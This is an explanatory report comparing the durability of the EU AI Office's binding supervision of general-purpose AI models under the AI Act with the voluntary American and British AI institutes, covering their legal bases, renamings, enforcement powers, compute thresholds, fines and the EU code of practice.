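# The EU AI Office's binding mandate on systemic risk, compared with the voluntary institutes of the United States and Britain

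## The three bodies, and what it means for a mandate to last

Since 2023, several governments have set up public bodies to examine the most capable general-purpose AI models. General-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, can do a wide range of tasks and go into many products. The dangers at issue are AI help with biological or chemical weapons, automated cyberattacks, and loss of human control over AI systems. European law uses the term "systemic risk" for a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

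The European Union passed a law, the AI Act, which binds every provider (a company that develops a model and places it on the EU market) and gives the European Commission power to investigate and fine. The United States and Britain founded institutes that test models by agreement with the developers and cannot compel them. In 2025, political priorities on both sides of the Atlantic shifted from AI safety towards security, growth and deregulation. This put both the law and the institutes under pressure at about the same time, so it is possible to compare how well each held up.

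### Who they are and what they may do

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and sits inside its department for communications networks, content and technology. The Commission founded it through the *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office*, which took effect that February, some months before the AI Act became law. Under Article 88 of the EU AI Act, the Commission alone supervises the providers of general-purpose models, and it must entrust that work to the Office. National authorities share in enforcing the rest of the Act, and *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) calls this arrangement hybrid. According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), the Commission can demand documents from a provider, evaluate a model (with access to source code if need be), require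 the provider to restrict or withdraw it, and impose a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the powers to enforce them followed a year later.

The US institute belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency within the Department of Commerce. The Biden administration founded it in late 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* reported that its main tasks looked much the same after the first renaming. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence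 (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. Its tasks also include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", a description that American officials could easily apply to the AI Act. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to heed the centre's findings.

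Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, hosted the world's first AI Safety Summit. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025 (UK AISI under either name). Like its American counterpart, it has no regulatory powers, but Transformer judged it the more influential of the two, with more money, more staff and working ties to bodies such as the National Cyber Security Centre.

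### The turn of 2025

The most public sign of the change came at the AI Action Summit, a successor to Sunak's summit, which France and India co-hosted in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. China signed the closing declaration, but the United States and Britain did not, as Hallam (2025) reported in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*. More than 60 governments signed, according to Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025), and the EU was among them.

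JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the delegates that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, which he recalled as the title of the conference a couple of years before (GZERO Media, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*, 2025). He criticised the EU's rules as excessive and warned that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". The French president, Emmanuel Macron, replied that AI needed rules to move forward (BBC, *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*).

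Britain gave different reasons for refusing to sign. A government spokesperson said that ministers agreed with much of the declaration but thought it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions of national security. Downing Street denied that it was following the United States. *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, an expert comment from the University of Oxford, attributed the refusal partly to Britain following the United States and partly to an older British preference for lighter regulation than the EU's.

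The refusals are poor evidence about anyone's commitment to work on catastrophic risk, because the declaration dealt mainly with inclusion, sustainability and digital divides. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, urged governments not to sign because it found the text so vague, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* records both. Likewise, the EU gave up little by signing. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, used the occasion to stress innovation and open-source technology. Vance's speech is better evidence, because he set out his administration's priorities. The US institute, which might have spoken for the older priorities, had no part in the summit, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*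 (2025).

Ten months later, in December 2025, the institutes' common forum dropped the word "safety" from its name. After a meeting in San Diego, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States had launched the network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, with a mission statement describing the members as technical organisations aiming to advance AI safety. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. UK AISI had dropped "safety" from its own name in February 2025, according to BABL AI's *International AI Safety Coalition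 Renames Itself to Emphasize AI Evaluation Science*.

The network's members continued to draw up common practice for evaluating models at a later meeting in Seoul, as the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* describes. The EU belonged to the network before and after the name change, but its law on systemic risk did not preserve the old name. The AI Act sets out what the Commission must supervise within the EU and has no bearing on what it agrees to abroad.

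In order, the main events of 2025 were these:

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January | President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI | FedScoop |
| 11 February | The United States and Britain decline to sign the Paris declaration | BBC |
| February | Britain renames its institute the AI Security Institute | BABL AI |
| June | The US Commerce Secretary turns the AI Safety Institute into CAISI | FedScoop |
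| 2 August | The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models begin to apply | Christoph |
| November | The Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus, which amends and partly delays the AI Act | Christoph |
| December | The international network drops "safety" from its name | UK government |

Europe shared in the turn, then, though it kept to the August date in the middle of it.

### Who can undo what

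How easily a government can end a mandate depends first on how many people have to agree. An American executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It needs no vote, and a successor can cancel it with a signature, as Trump did with Biden's. But a president cannot change a statute by order. In September 2026 Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", but only "to the maximum extent permitted by law" (quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The instruction covers official communications and other non-statutory documents, as TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* explains. It does not change the old term in laws Congress has already passed.

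A ministerial decision is just as easy to reverse, and a lower-ranking official can do it. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, announced a new name and mission for the US institute in June 2025. Ministers created UK AISI inside a department and could likewise reorganise or close it without a vote in Parliament.

Only a legislature can repeal a national statute. In the United States, repeal requires both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each house to override a veto. In Britain, a government with a solid majority in the House of Commons can repeal almost any Act, so a British statute would protect an institute better against a hostile minister than against a hostile government.

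The AI Act is an EU regulation, a law that applies directly in every member state. Only the Commission can propose to amend or repeal a regulation. The European Parliament and the Council, in which the national governments sit, must then agree on the same text. The Council normally needs the support of 55 percent of the member states, representing 65 percent of the EU's population. The preamble to the Digital Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, records that the draft also went to the national parliaments, and that the European Central Bank and two advisory committees gave opinions.

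The legislative procedure can move quickly when the Commission, Parliament and most governments want the same change. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, the European Parliament (2026) adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the text reached the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, eight months after the proposal. The AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal in April 2021 to entry into force on 1 August 2024. The Commission holds the mandate on systemic risk and is also the only institution that can propose to reduce it.

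As an organisation, the AI Office rests on an executive decision, much as the two institutes do. That decision, of January 2024, expressly allows for revision once the AI Act is in place, and the Commission could split the Office or move it to another department without asking Parliament. The definition printed with Article 64 of the AI Act, however, makes "AI Office" a function of the Commission and counts every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission. If the Commission dissolved the Office, it would still have to supervise general-purpose models.

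### Why a statute might protect a mandate

Repeal takes votes and time that politicians would often rather use for something else. Ending an agency is also irreversible, and replacing it is expensive, as Carpenter and Lewis stress in *Political Learning from Rare Events*.

A statute can also give outsiders rights. A company that builds a product on another firm's general-purpose model may complain to the European Commission if it believes the firm has broken the rules. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains how. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the Commission, can issue a formal alert about a systemic risk, and such an alert is one of the grounds for an evaluation. Nobody has a comparable right to complain that a voluntary institute failed to test something.

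Courts can also stop an executive from ignoring a law, but under the AI Act they can restrain the Commission much more easily than they can make it act. A provider can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice of the EU, so judges can hold the Commission within its powers. A member state can sue the Commission for failing to act, but only if the Commission had a duty to act, and the Act places duties mostly on providers. The Commission "may" request documents, evaluate a model or impose a fine, which leaves those decisions to its discretion.

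### What happened to American agencies

Data exist for the United States on whether statutes keep agencies alive. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, used the United States Government Manual, the federal government's official handbook, to list 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997. He followed each one year by year until it ended or the period ran out. By the close of 1997, 251 were gone. The article gives this as 62 percent, but 251 out of 426 is 59 percent, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. Either figure contradicts the common belief that government agencies last for ever. Herbert Kaufman's 1976 study had found only 27 terminations, but Lewis objected that Kaufman had compared the agencies of 1923 with those of 1973 and so missed every agency that was both created and ended in between.

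To find out what made termination more likely, Lewis estimated a Cox proportional hazards model. The hazard is the chance that an agency ends in a given year, provided that it has lasted until then. In the model it takes the form

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

where t is the agency's age, h₀(t) is a baseline that the method leaves unestimated, and each x is a characteristic of the agency or of the political situation. For agencies that owed their existence to a statute and not to executive action, the coefficient b was −0.73 in one version of the model and −0.68 in another. Since exp(−0.73) is about 0.48 and exp(−0.68) about 0.51, a statutory agency faced roughly half the yearly hazard of an otherwise similar agency without a statute. Kaufman had found no such difference.

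However, an agency's hazard of termination was about 67 percent higher under a president from the party opposed to the founding president, and about twice as high when one party held both Congress and the White House. When one party founded an agency while in full control and the other party later took full control, the agency was about 20 percent less likely to survive ten years.

Half the hazard is a large difference, but it applies only loosely to the three bodies. Congress probably passes statutes more readily for agencies that already have wide support, and the model cannot separate the effect of the statute from that of the support. Lewis controlled for size only roughly, by whether an agency had its own line in the budget. He also left out research institutions and offices too small for the Manual, and the US institute may well be both. He counted an agency as alive if it merely changed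 its name or moved whole into a larger one, so by his rule the US institute has survived both renamings. None of this applies to the EU, where no change of government replaces the whole executive and legislature at once.

Lewis argued that if politicians can end agencies so often, an agency's structure is a weak way to bind their successors, and that detailed statutes, fixed procedures or budgetary devices may work better. This argument fits the AI Act better than the survival figures do, because the Act is a detailed statute that contains little about the AI Office as an organisation and a good deal about what providers must do.

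His cases also show why we should track a body's survival separately from the survival of its function. In 1995 Congress eliminated the Bureau of Mines, along with its staff and most of its functions. The National Biological Service lost its independence too, but most of its people and work moved to the US Geological Survey. An office can also keep its name but stop doing its work, and a count of terminations would miss this.

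### How a mandate fades without repeal

A government that wants less from a regulator can usually withhold money instead of abolishing it. The AI Office's founding decision provides for staff who already work in its parent department or are redeployed within it, "in the light of budgetary constraints", and for operating money from an existing EU programme. The AI Act gave the Commission new powers, but it still needs money to hire people to use them. The US institute receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget (Associated Press, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026).

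The government can also add tasks. The same decision gave the AI Office two jobs from the beginning, helping to enforce the AI Act and supporting the competitiveness and growth of the EU economy. Christoph warned in May 2026 that the Digital Omnibus would give it more systems to supervise while its unit for systemic risk was still small. Each new duty may be sensible in itself, but the same people have to do them all.

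New leadership can change what a body does without altering its written mission. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that the US institute had no permanent leader and that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had relayed a report that three of the institute's senior officials would move to the White House. Some observers expected these closer ties to bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money, while others feared that its findings would become less independent. A statute specifying whom the institute reports to would have made the rearrangement harder.

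Last, officials can leave their powers unused. Christoph worried that the Commission might fall back on informal talks with providers, who would then treat compliance as optional. For a voluntary institute the nearest equivalent is silence, and the US institute has stopped publishing its research. Unused powers are hard to interpret from outside, because a regulator that opens no case may be settling matters in private or may have found nothing wrong.

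A statute offers only partial protection against all four. But a later Commission can take up a neglected legal power without anyone's consent, whereas a voluntary institute whose agreements have lapsed has to persuade the companies again.

### Six yardsticks

Durability here means how far a body keeps its legal basis, its remit on catastrophic risk and its working capacity when politics changes. It can be checked against six criteria, which do not add up to a single score. Because there are only three bodies, and they differ in wealth, expertise and closeness to the developers as well as in law, a good result on one criterion may not be due to the law.

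1. Legal basis: which instrument gives the body its task, and who could take the task away. This bears on whether a mandate exists at all, and a body can keep its legal basis while it loses everything else on the list.
2. Stated remit on catastrophic risk: whether official documents still assign the body work on dangers such as biological weapons or loss of control. The list of tasks is better evidence than the name, as the first American renaming showed.
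3. Money and staff: the budget for work on the most capable models, and the number of people able to evaluate them. Published comparisons need care. Transformer put UK AISI's funding at almost six times that of the US institute, and the Associated Press at about eight.
4. Access to models: whether the body sees a model before release or only afterwards, how deeply it may look, and whether the developer can refuse.
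5. Publication of findings: whether outsiders can read what the body found, and how soon. A body may go on testing and tell only the government or the developer, in which case part of its function survives and the public cannot judge how well.
6. Use of powers: for the Commission, the requests for information, evaluations, required measures and fines that it actually issues. The institutes have no such powers, so the fair equivalent is the tests they run and the changes that developers make as a result.

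## What the AI Act lets the Commission do about systemic risk

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, identifies which models carry systemic risk, places extra duties on their providers and lets the Commission enforce them. The Digital Omnibus did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) notes.

### Which models the rules cover

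Article 3(65) of the AI Act, as it stands in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, limits systemic risk to dangers that stem from what it calls the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' wide reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale through the chain of companies that build on a model.

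The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples of systemic risk: loss of control, offensive cyber operations, harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights, and incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. The mandate therefore covers the catastrophic dangers that led the United States and Britain to found their institutes, as well as other risks.

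Officials would find it hard to compare every new model with the most advanced ones, so the Act adds a presumption based on computing power. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online edition of the law, presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations in total. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, and 10²⁵ is ten million billion billion.

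Developers commonly estimate training compute with a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that it processes in training. For each token, the computer needs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, the estimate is

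6 × 10¹¹ × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵

which is a fifth above the line. If the developer had stopped at 16 trillion tokens, the same model would have come to 9.6 × 10²⁴ and escaped the presumption. Further training after the main run also counts towards the total, so a model can start below the line and cross it later.

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after its model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will. A company planning the training run in the example can do the multiplication beforehand, so its two weeks may begin before the model exists. If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model once it finds out.

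A provider can try to rebut the presumption by arguing, along with its notification, that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider bears the burden of proof. If its arguments fall short, the Commission must reject them, and the model stays classified as posing systemic risk.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII when it does so. SpringLex's *Annex XIII* (2024) lists the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the amount of compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools, and the number of users. The Annex presumes that a model has a high market impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the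 EU have access to it. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation, but only after six months and with new reasons. The Commission must publish and update a list of models with systemic risk.

### What providers owe

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties unless their model carries systemic risk.

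Under Article 54, a provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU before placing a model on the market there. The representative keeps the technical documentation for ten years and answers to the AI Office. If it has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must give up the role and tell the Office why. Most leading developers are American, so the requirement gives European officials someone within the EU's jurisdiction to deal with.

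Article 55 adds four duties for the providers of models with systemic risk:

- Evaluate the model with standardised, up-to-date methods. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model behave dangerously.
- Assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including the sources of those risks, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use.
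- Keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the AI Office without undue delay.
- Protect the model, and the physical infrastructure on which it runs, with adequate cybersecurity.

Two of these duties depend on wording elsewhere in the Act. The definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. These harms have all already happened, so on a literal reading a provider need not report a near miss. The duty to assess risks from a model's "development" is in tension with Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. This later contributed to a dispute over internal testing.

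Under this scheme, providers test their own models and the Commission checks their work, whereas the American and British institutes test models themselves. The Commission can therefore supervise many models without testing each one, but its supervision depends on how honestly and competently the providers test.

Article 55 sets no limit on acceptable risk and lists no forbidden capabilities. It also doesn't define "adequate" cybersecurity or the "state of the art" in testing, and the code of practice fills in much of this detail. A European technical standard would give providers more certainty, because the Act presumes that a provider complies if it follows one. But as of October 2026, the Commission had not yet asked the standards bodies to write one for general-purpose models, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date.

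### From a request to a fine

Enforcement would normally begin with a request for information under Article 91. The Commission can demand the documents a provider must already keep and any further information it needs to judge compliance. Christoph treats this power as the foundation of all the others, because officials cannot tell whether a developer complies without knowing what its model can do and how the developer trained it.

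If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The Office may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, and the article does not require it to request information first in that case, so officials could skip that step when the matter is urgent.

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission request access to a model through an API, which allows outside software to send it queries, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Each request must give its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and state the fines for refusing. Before making a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards. A company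 that refuses the Commission commits an offence, rather than just risking some goodwill as it would by refusing the American or British institute.

Article 93 lets the Commission order a provider to comply with its duties or reduce a risk. In the most serious cases, the Commission can restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. These orders would work well against a model that runs only on its developer's servers, but a recall would achieve much less once thousands of people have downloaded the model.

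A provider may avoid an order by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. If the commitments address the systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, which lets a company settle an investigation by promising to change its behaviour, without a formal finding that it broke the law. Such a settlement can reduce a risk years before a court case would end, if the promises are specific enough to enforce.

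The scientific panel can prompt action at several of these points. Under Article 90, its members can send the AI Office a reasoned alert if they suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for classification. The panel has 60 independent experts and held its first meeting shortly before enforcement began in August 2026. Its alerts bring in outside judgement, which is useful if Commission officials are reluctant to look into a model, but the Commission may decline to act on them.

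Fines back up all of this. The ceiling under Article 101 is the higher of two amounts:

maximum fine = the larger of 3% of annual worldwide turnover and €15 million

The ceiling on a fine is €15 million or 3 percent of the provider's turnover, whichever is larger. The percentage sets the ceiling once turnover exceeds €500 million. A provider with a turnover of €200 million could therefore be fined up to €15 million, or 7.5 percent of its turnover, and one with a turnover of €10 billion up to €300 million. Christoph estimates that the ceiling for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. Other EU laws allow higher percentages, up to 6 percent under the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, and up to 4 percent under the data protection law.

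Christoph also gives a lower ceiling, of 1 percent of turnover or €7.5 million, for providers that ignore a request for information or refuse access for an evaluation. The European Commission's *Article 101* instead sets a single ceiling for four offences: infringing the Act's relevant provisions, failing to answer a request for information or answering it misleadingly, failing to carry out a required measure, and denying access for an evaluation. Christoph's figures match a tier in Article 99 for giving misleading information to national authorities or to the bodies that certify AI systems.

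The difference could affect how a provider behaves. Under the actual text, a provider with a turnover of €10 billion risks a fine of up to €300 million whether it refuses access or lets the evaluators in and they find a serious breach. If the maximum fine for refusing access were 1 percent of turnover, a provider that expected an evaluation to uncover such a breach could limit its exposure to €100 million by keeping the evaluators out.

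The Commission can fine a provider only for an intentional or negligent infringement. It must first share its preliminary findings and give the provider a chance to respond. In setting the amount, it considers the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and any commitments the provider has made under Article 93 or a code of practice. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment", a charge that grows with each day of non-compliance, but does not authorise one, so a provider that refuses to comply faces a capped fine instead.

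These articles do not require a provider to get the Commission's approval before releasing a model. The provider must notify the Commission, test the model and mitigate its risks, and the Commission can intervene if it objects. Even under binding law, how early officials see a model depends partly on the provider's cooperation, and if the Office learns of a danger late, the model may already be in wide use.

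### A year of duties without powers

Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them did not begin until 2 August 2026. During that year, a provider could break its duties without risking a fine from the Commission.

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* presents the year-long gap as part of the Act's design. During that year, the AI Office received information from providers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them about how to assess and mitigate systemic risk. It also prepared the structures and skills needed to use its powers. The Office still regards these dialogues as its first tool, and intended to use its formal powers only where dialogue was not enough.

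The Office spent its first year of supervision working much like a voluntary institute, talking to companies it could not compel. But the companies already had legal duties and knew when the Office would gain the power to compel them. The year is therefore a poor test of what binding powers achieve, though it may show something about how companies respond when they expect such powers.

Older models have longer to comply. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) refers providers to Article 111(3), which gives them until 2 August 2027 to bring models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 into line. Models released on or after that date get no grace period. The extension matters less at the frontier, because the leading companies replace their best models every few months. It could matter more for an older model that people continue to download and modify.

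### Who can change which part

Only Parliament and the Council can change the parts of the mandate set out in the Act's articles, but the Commission can change other parts with much less involvement from them.

| Part of the mandate | Where it stands | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of general-purpose model and systemic risk | Article 3 | Parliament and Council |
| Providers' duties | Articles 53 to 55 | Parliament and Council |
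| Powers and maximum fine | Articles 91 to 93 and 101 | Parliament and Council |
| Compute threshold | Article 51 | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects |
| Criteria for designating smaller models | Annex XIII | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects |
| Detailed procedure for evaluations and fines | Implementing acts | Commission, with a committee of the member states |
| Guidelines on how to read the Act | Commission document | Commission |
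| Existence and structure of the AI Office | Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 | Commission |

The compute threshold gives the Commission the most room to change the scope of the mandate. Article 51 directs it to update the threshold when necessary, to account for better algorithms and more efficient hardware. It does so by delegated act, a measure it adopts under a power granted by the legislature. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and can extend this by another three. The act takes effect unless a majority in either institution objects, whereas an ordinary amendment needs the approval of both.

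The Commission can change which providers Article 55 binds without amending the article. If it raised the threshold to 10²⁶, the model in the worked example, at 1.2 × 10²⁵, would no longer be presumed to have high-impact capabilities. Its provider would then owe none of the article's four duties, unless tests showed that the model had those capabilities or the Commission designated it.

Any new threshold the Commission sets must reflect the state of the art. A recital, one of the explanatory passages that precede the articles, adds that thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk (artificialintelligenceact.eu). This leaves the Commission wide room to judge which number predicts risk best, but a court could annul a delegated act that went beyond the power in Article 51.

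Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany had pressed for a higher threshold to lighten the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider plans to simplify EU digital law.

A higher threshold would not necessarily weaken the mandate. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the 2023 threshold within months. An office with few specialists might supervise ten models well but not fifty, and models trained with 10²⁵ operations are no longer near the frontier. If the Commission raised the threshold too far, though, it could exempt capable models from every duty specific to systemic risk, more quickly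 and with less public debate than an amendment would involve.

The Commission has moved slowly so far. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), relying on a report by the news service MLex, says that an internal Commission note from early 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but gave low priority to updating the criteria for systemic risk. On 27 July 2026 the threshold in Article 51 was still 10²⁵, and the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes it as under review.

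The top priority in that note was an implementing act on the procedure for enforcing the rules, including safeguards and fines. The AI Act requires the Commission to adopt such measures, and representatives of the member states vote on the drafts. The measures cannot add to the Commission's powers or remove any. But a provider could more easily challenge an evaluation or a fine in court if the Commission had left the procedure unsettled, so delay can weaken those powers in practice.

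The AI Office itself has the least protection, because the Commission can rewrite the decision that created it. The powers would survive, since the Act treats the Office and the Commission as one body, and would pass to whichever officials took over the Office's work. But the Act sets no minimum number of specialists, so those officials might not include anyone able to evaluate an advanced model.

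### Where the definitions leave gaps

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that the Act's definitions tie systemic risk too closely to individual frontier models. In finance, where the term comes from, systemic risk refers to the breakdown of a whole system, often because one failure sets off others. By analogy, several ordinary AI models that share the same flaw could cause widespread damage if banks or public authorities all relied on them. Large-scale discrimination and manipulation do not require the most advanced model either. Because a compute threshold does not measure how widely a system is used, it can miss a small one that many institutions depend on and include a large one that hardly anyone uses.

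This objection is sound if the aim is to cover every way AI could destabilise a society. But the Act's narrower definition has a practical advantage for work on catastrophic risk, because it focuses a small office on a limited number of developers and on dangers, such as biological weapons, that depend heavily on what a model can do. If the definition included every harm that spreads through institutions, the same officials would have far more to watch.

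A second group of critics points to a model that might be dangerous yet seems to fall outside the rules altogether. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines ESM3, a model that designs proteins. A user supplies some information about a protein's amino acid sequence, three-dimensional structure or biological function, and the model fills in the rest. ESM3 comes in three sizes, with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download the smallest, while the developer offers the larger two through its own interface with safety filters.

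To judge the danger, Qureshi and colleagues divided a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They concluded that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, building it, turning it into a weapon and learning from tests. They acknowledged that these judgements are subjective.

It is unclear whether the AI Act applies to ESM3, a protein model. Article 51 covers only general-purpose models, which must show "significant generality" and perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. The Act does not specify whether a wide range of tasks within biology is enough. One recital supports covering ESM3, since it attributes significant generality to models with at least a billion parameters trained on large amounts of data by self-supervision (learning from unlabelled data). But the next recital's examples are text, audio, images and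 video, not proteins.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that ESM3 is not a general-purpose model. As a general indication, they treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language. They exclude models built specifically for tasks such as playing chess or simulating physical systems. ESM3 neither receives nor produces human language. If it is not a general-purpose model, the Commission cannot designate it as one with systemic risk, even though Annex XIII mentions inputs and outputs such as biological sequences among the factors to consider.

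Qureshi and colleagues report that training the smallest version took 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations, ten times the guidelines' 10²³, but that figure probably belongs to the largest version. Under the rule of thumb, the smallest version's 1.4 billion parameters and the reported 771 billion tokens come to only about 6.5 × 10²¹ operations, some 165 times less. The largest version's 98 billion parameters give about 4.5 × 10²³, and repeated passes over the data could explain the remaining difference. If the published figure does belong to the largest version, then the smallest, which anyone can download, fails the guidelines' test on compute as well as on language.

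The Commission partly answers this criticism in its guidelines. It chose language as the test because models that generate language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and because, in its view, no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities. This is a reasonable account of generality, but it does not address whether a specialised model can be dangerous.

Peppin and colleagues (2025), whom Qureshi and colleagues cite, argue that current biological tools are capable but unlikely to add much to the real-world risk of an attack, and that this risk is hard to assess without robust models of it. Qureshi and colleagues reply with earlier work by Sandberg and Nelson, who used a mathematical model to argue that making several steps of an attack easier raises its chance of success, even if no single tool gets an attacker through every step. The reply shows how a tool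 such as ESM3 could matter, but not how much it would help an attacker, since laboratory skills and materials remain obstacles.

The legal point holds despite this disagreement, because the definition would also exclude a later protein model that proved much more dangerous than ESM3. The developer of such a model might also invoke Article 2(6), which exempts models made and used solely for scientific research, though that would be difficult for a company selling commercial licences. The Commission could revise its guidelines without anyone's consent to try to cover biological models, but the guidelines do not bind the Court of Justice. If the Court ruled that a model confined to proteins lacks significant generality, Parliament and the Council would have to amend Article 3(63) before the Commission could designate such a model.

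## The code of practice for the most advanced models

Independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to give providers one recognised way of showing that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, and signing it is voluntary. The Commission enforces the Act, which binds every provider whether or not it has signed the code. It can fine a provider for breaching the Act, but not for breaching the code alone.

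*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters concern all providers of general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter concerns only the few companies whose models carry systemic risk, and it contains much of the practical detail that Article 55 leaves out.

### What signing brings

Article 55(2) of the AI Act lets a provider rely on a code of practice to show that it meets its duties on systemic risk, until a European technical standard exists. Article 56 makes the AI Office responsible for encouraging such codes and their revision. The Commission and the AI Board both judged the code adequate for showing compliance. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported the Commission's confirmation on 1 August 2025, the day before providers' duties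 began.

Adherence to the code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act, according to the code's objectives as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. If a signatory followed every step of the code and still failed to deal with a serious risk, the Commission could act against it under Article 55.

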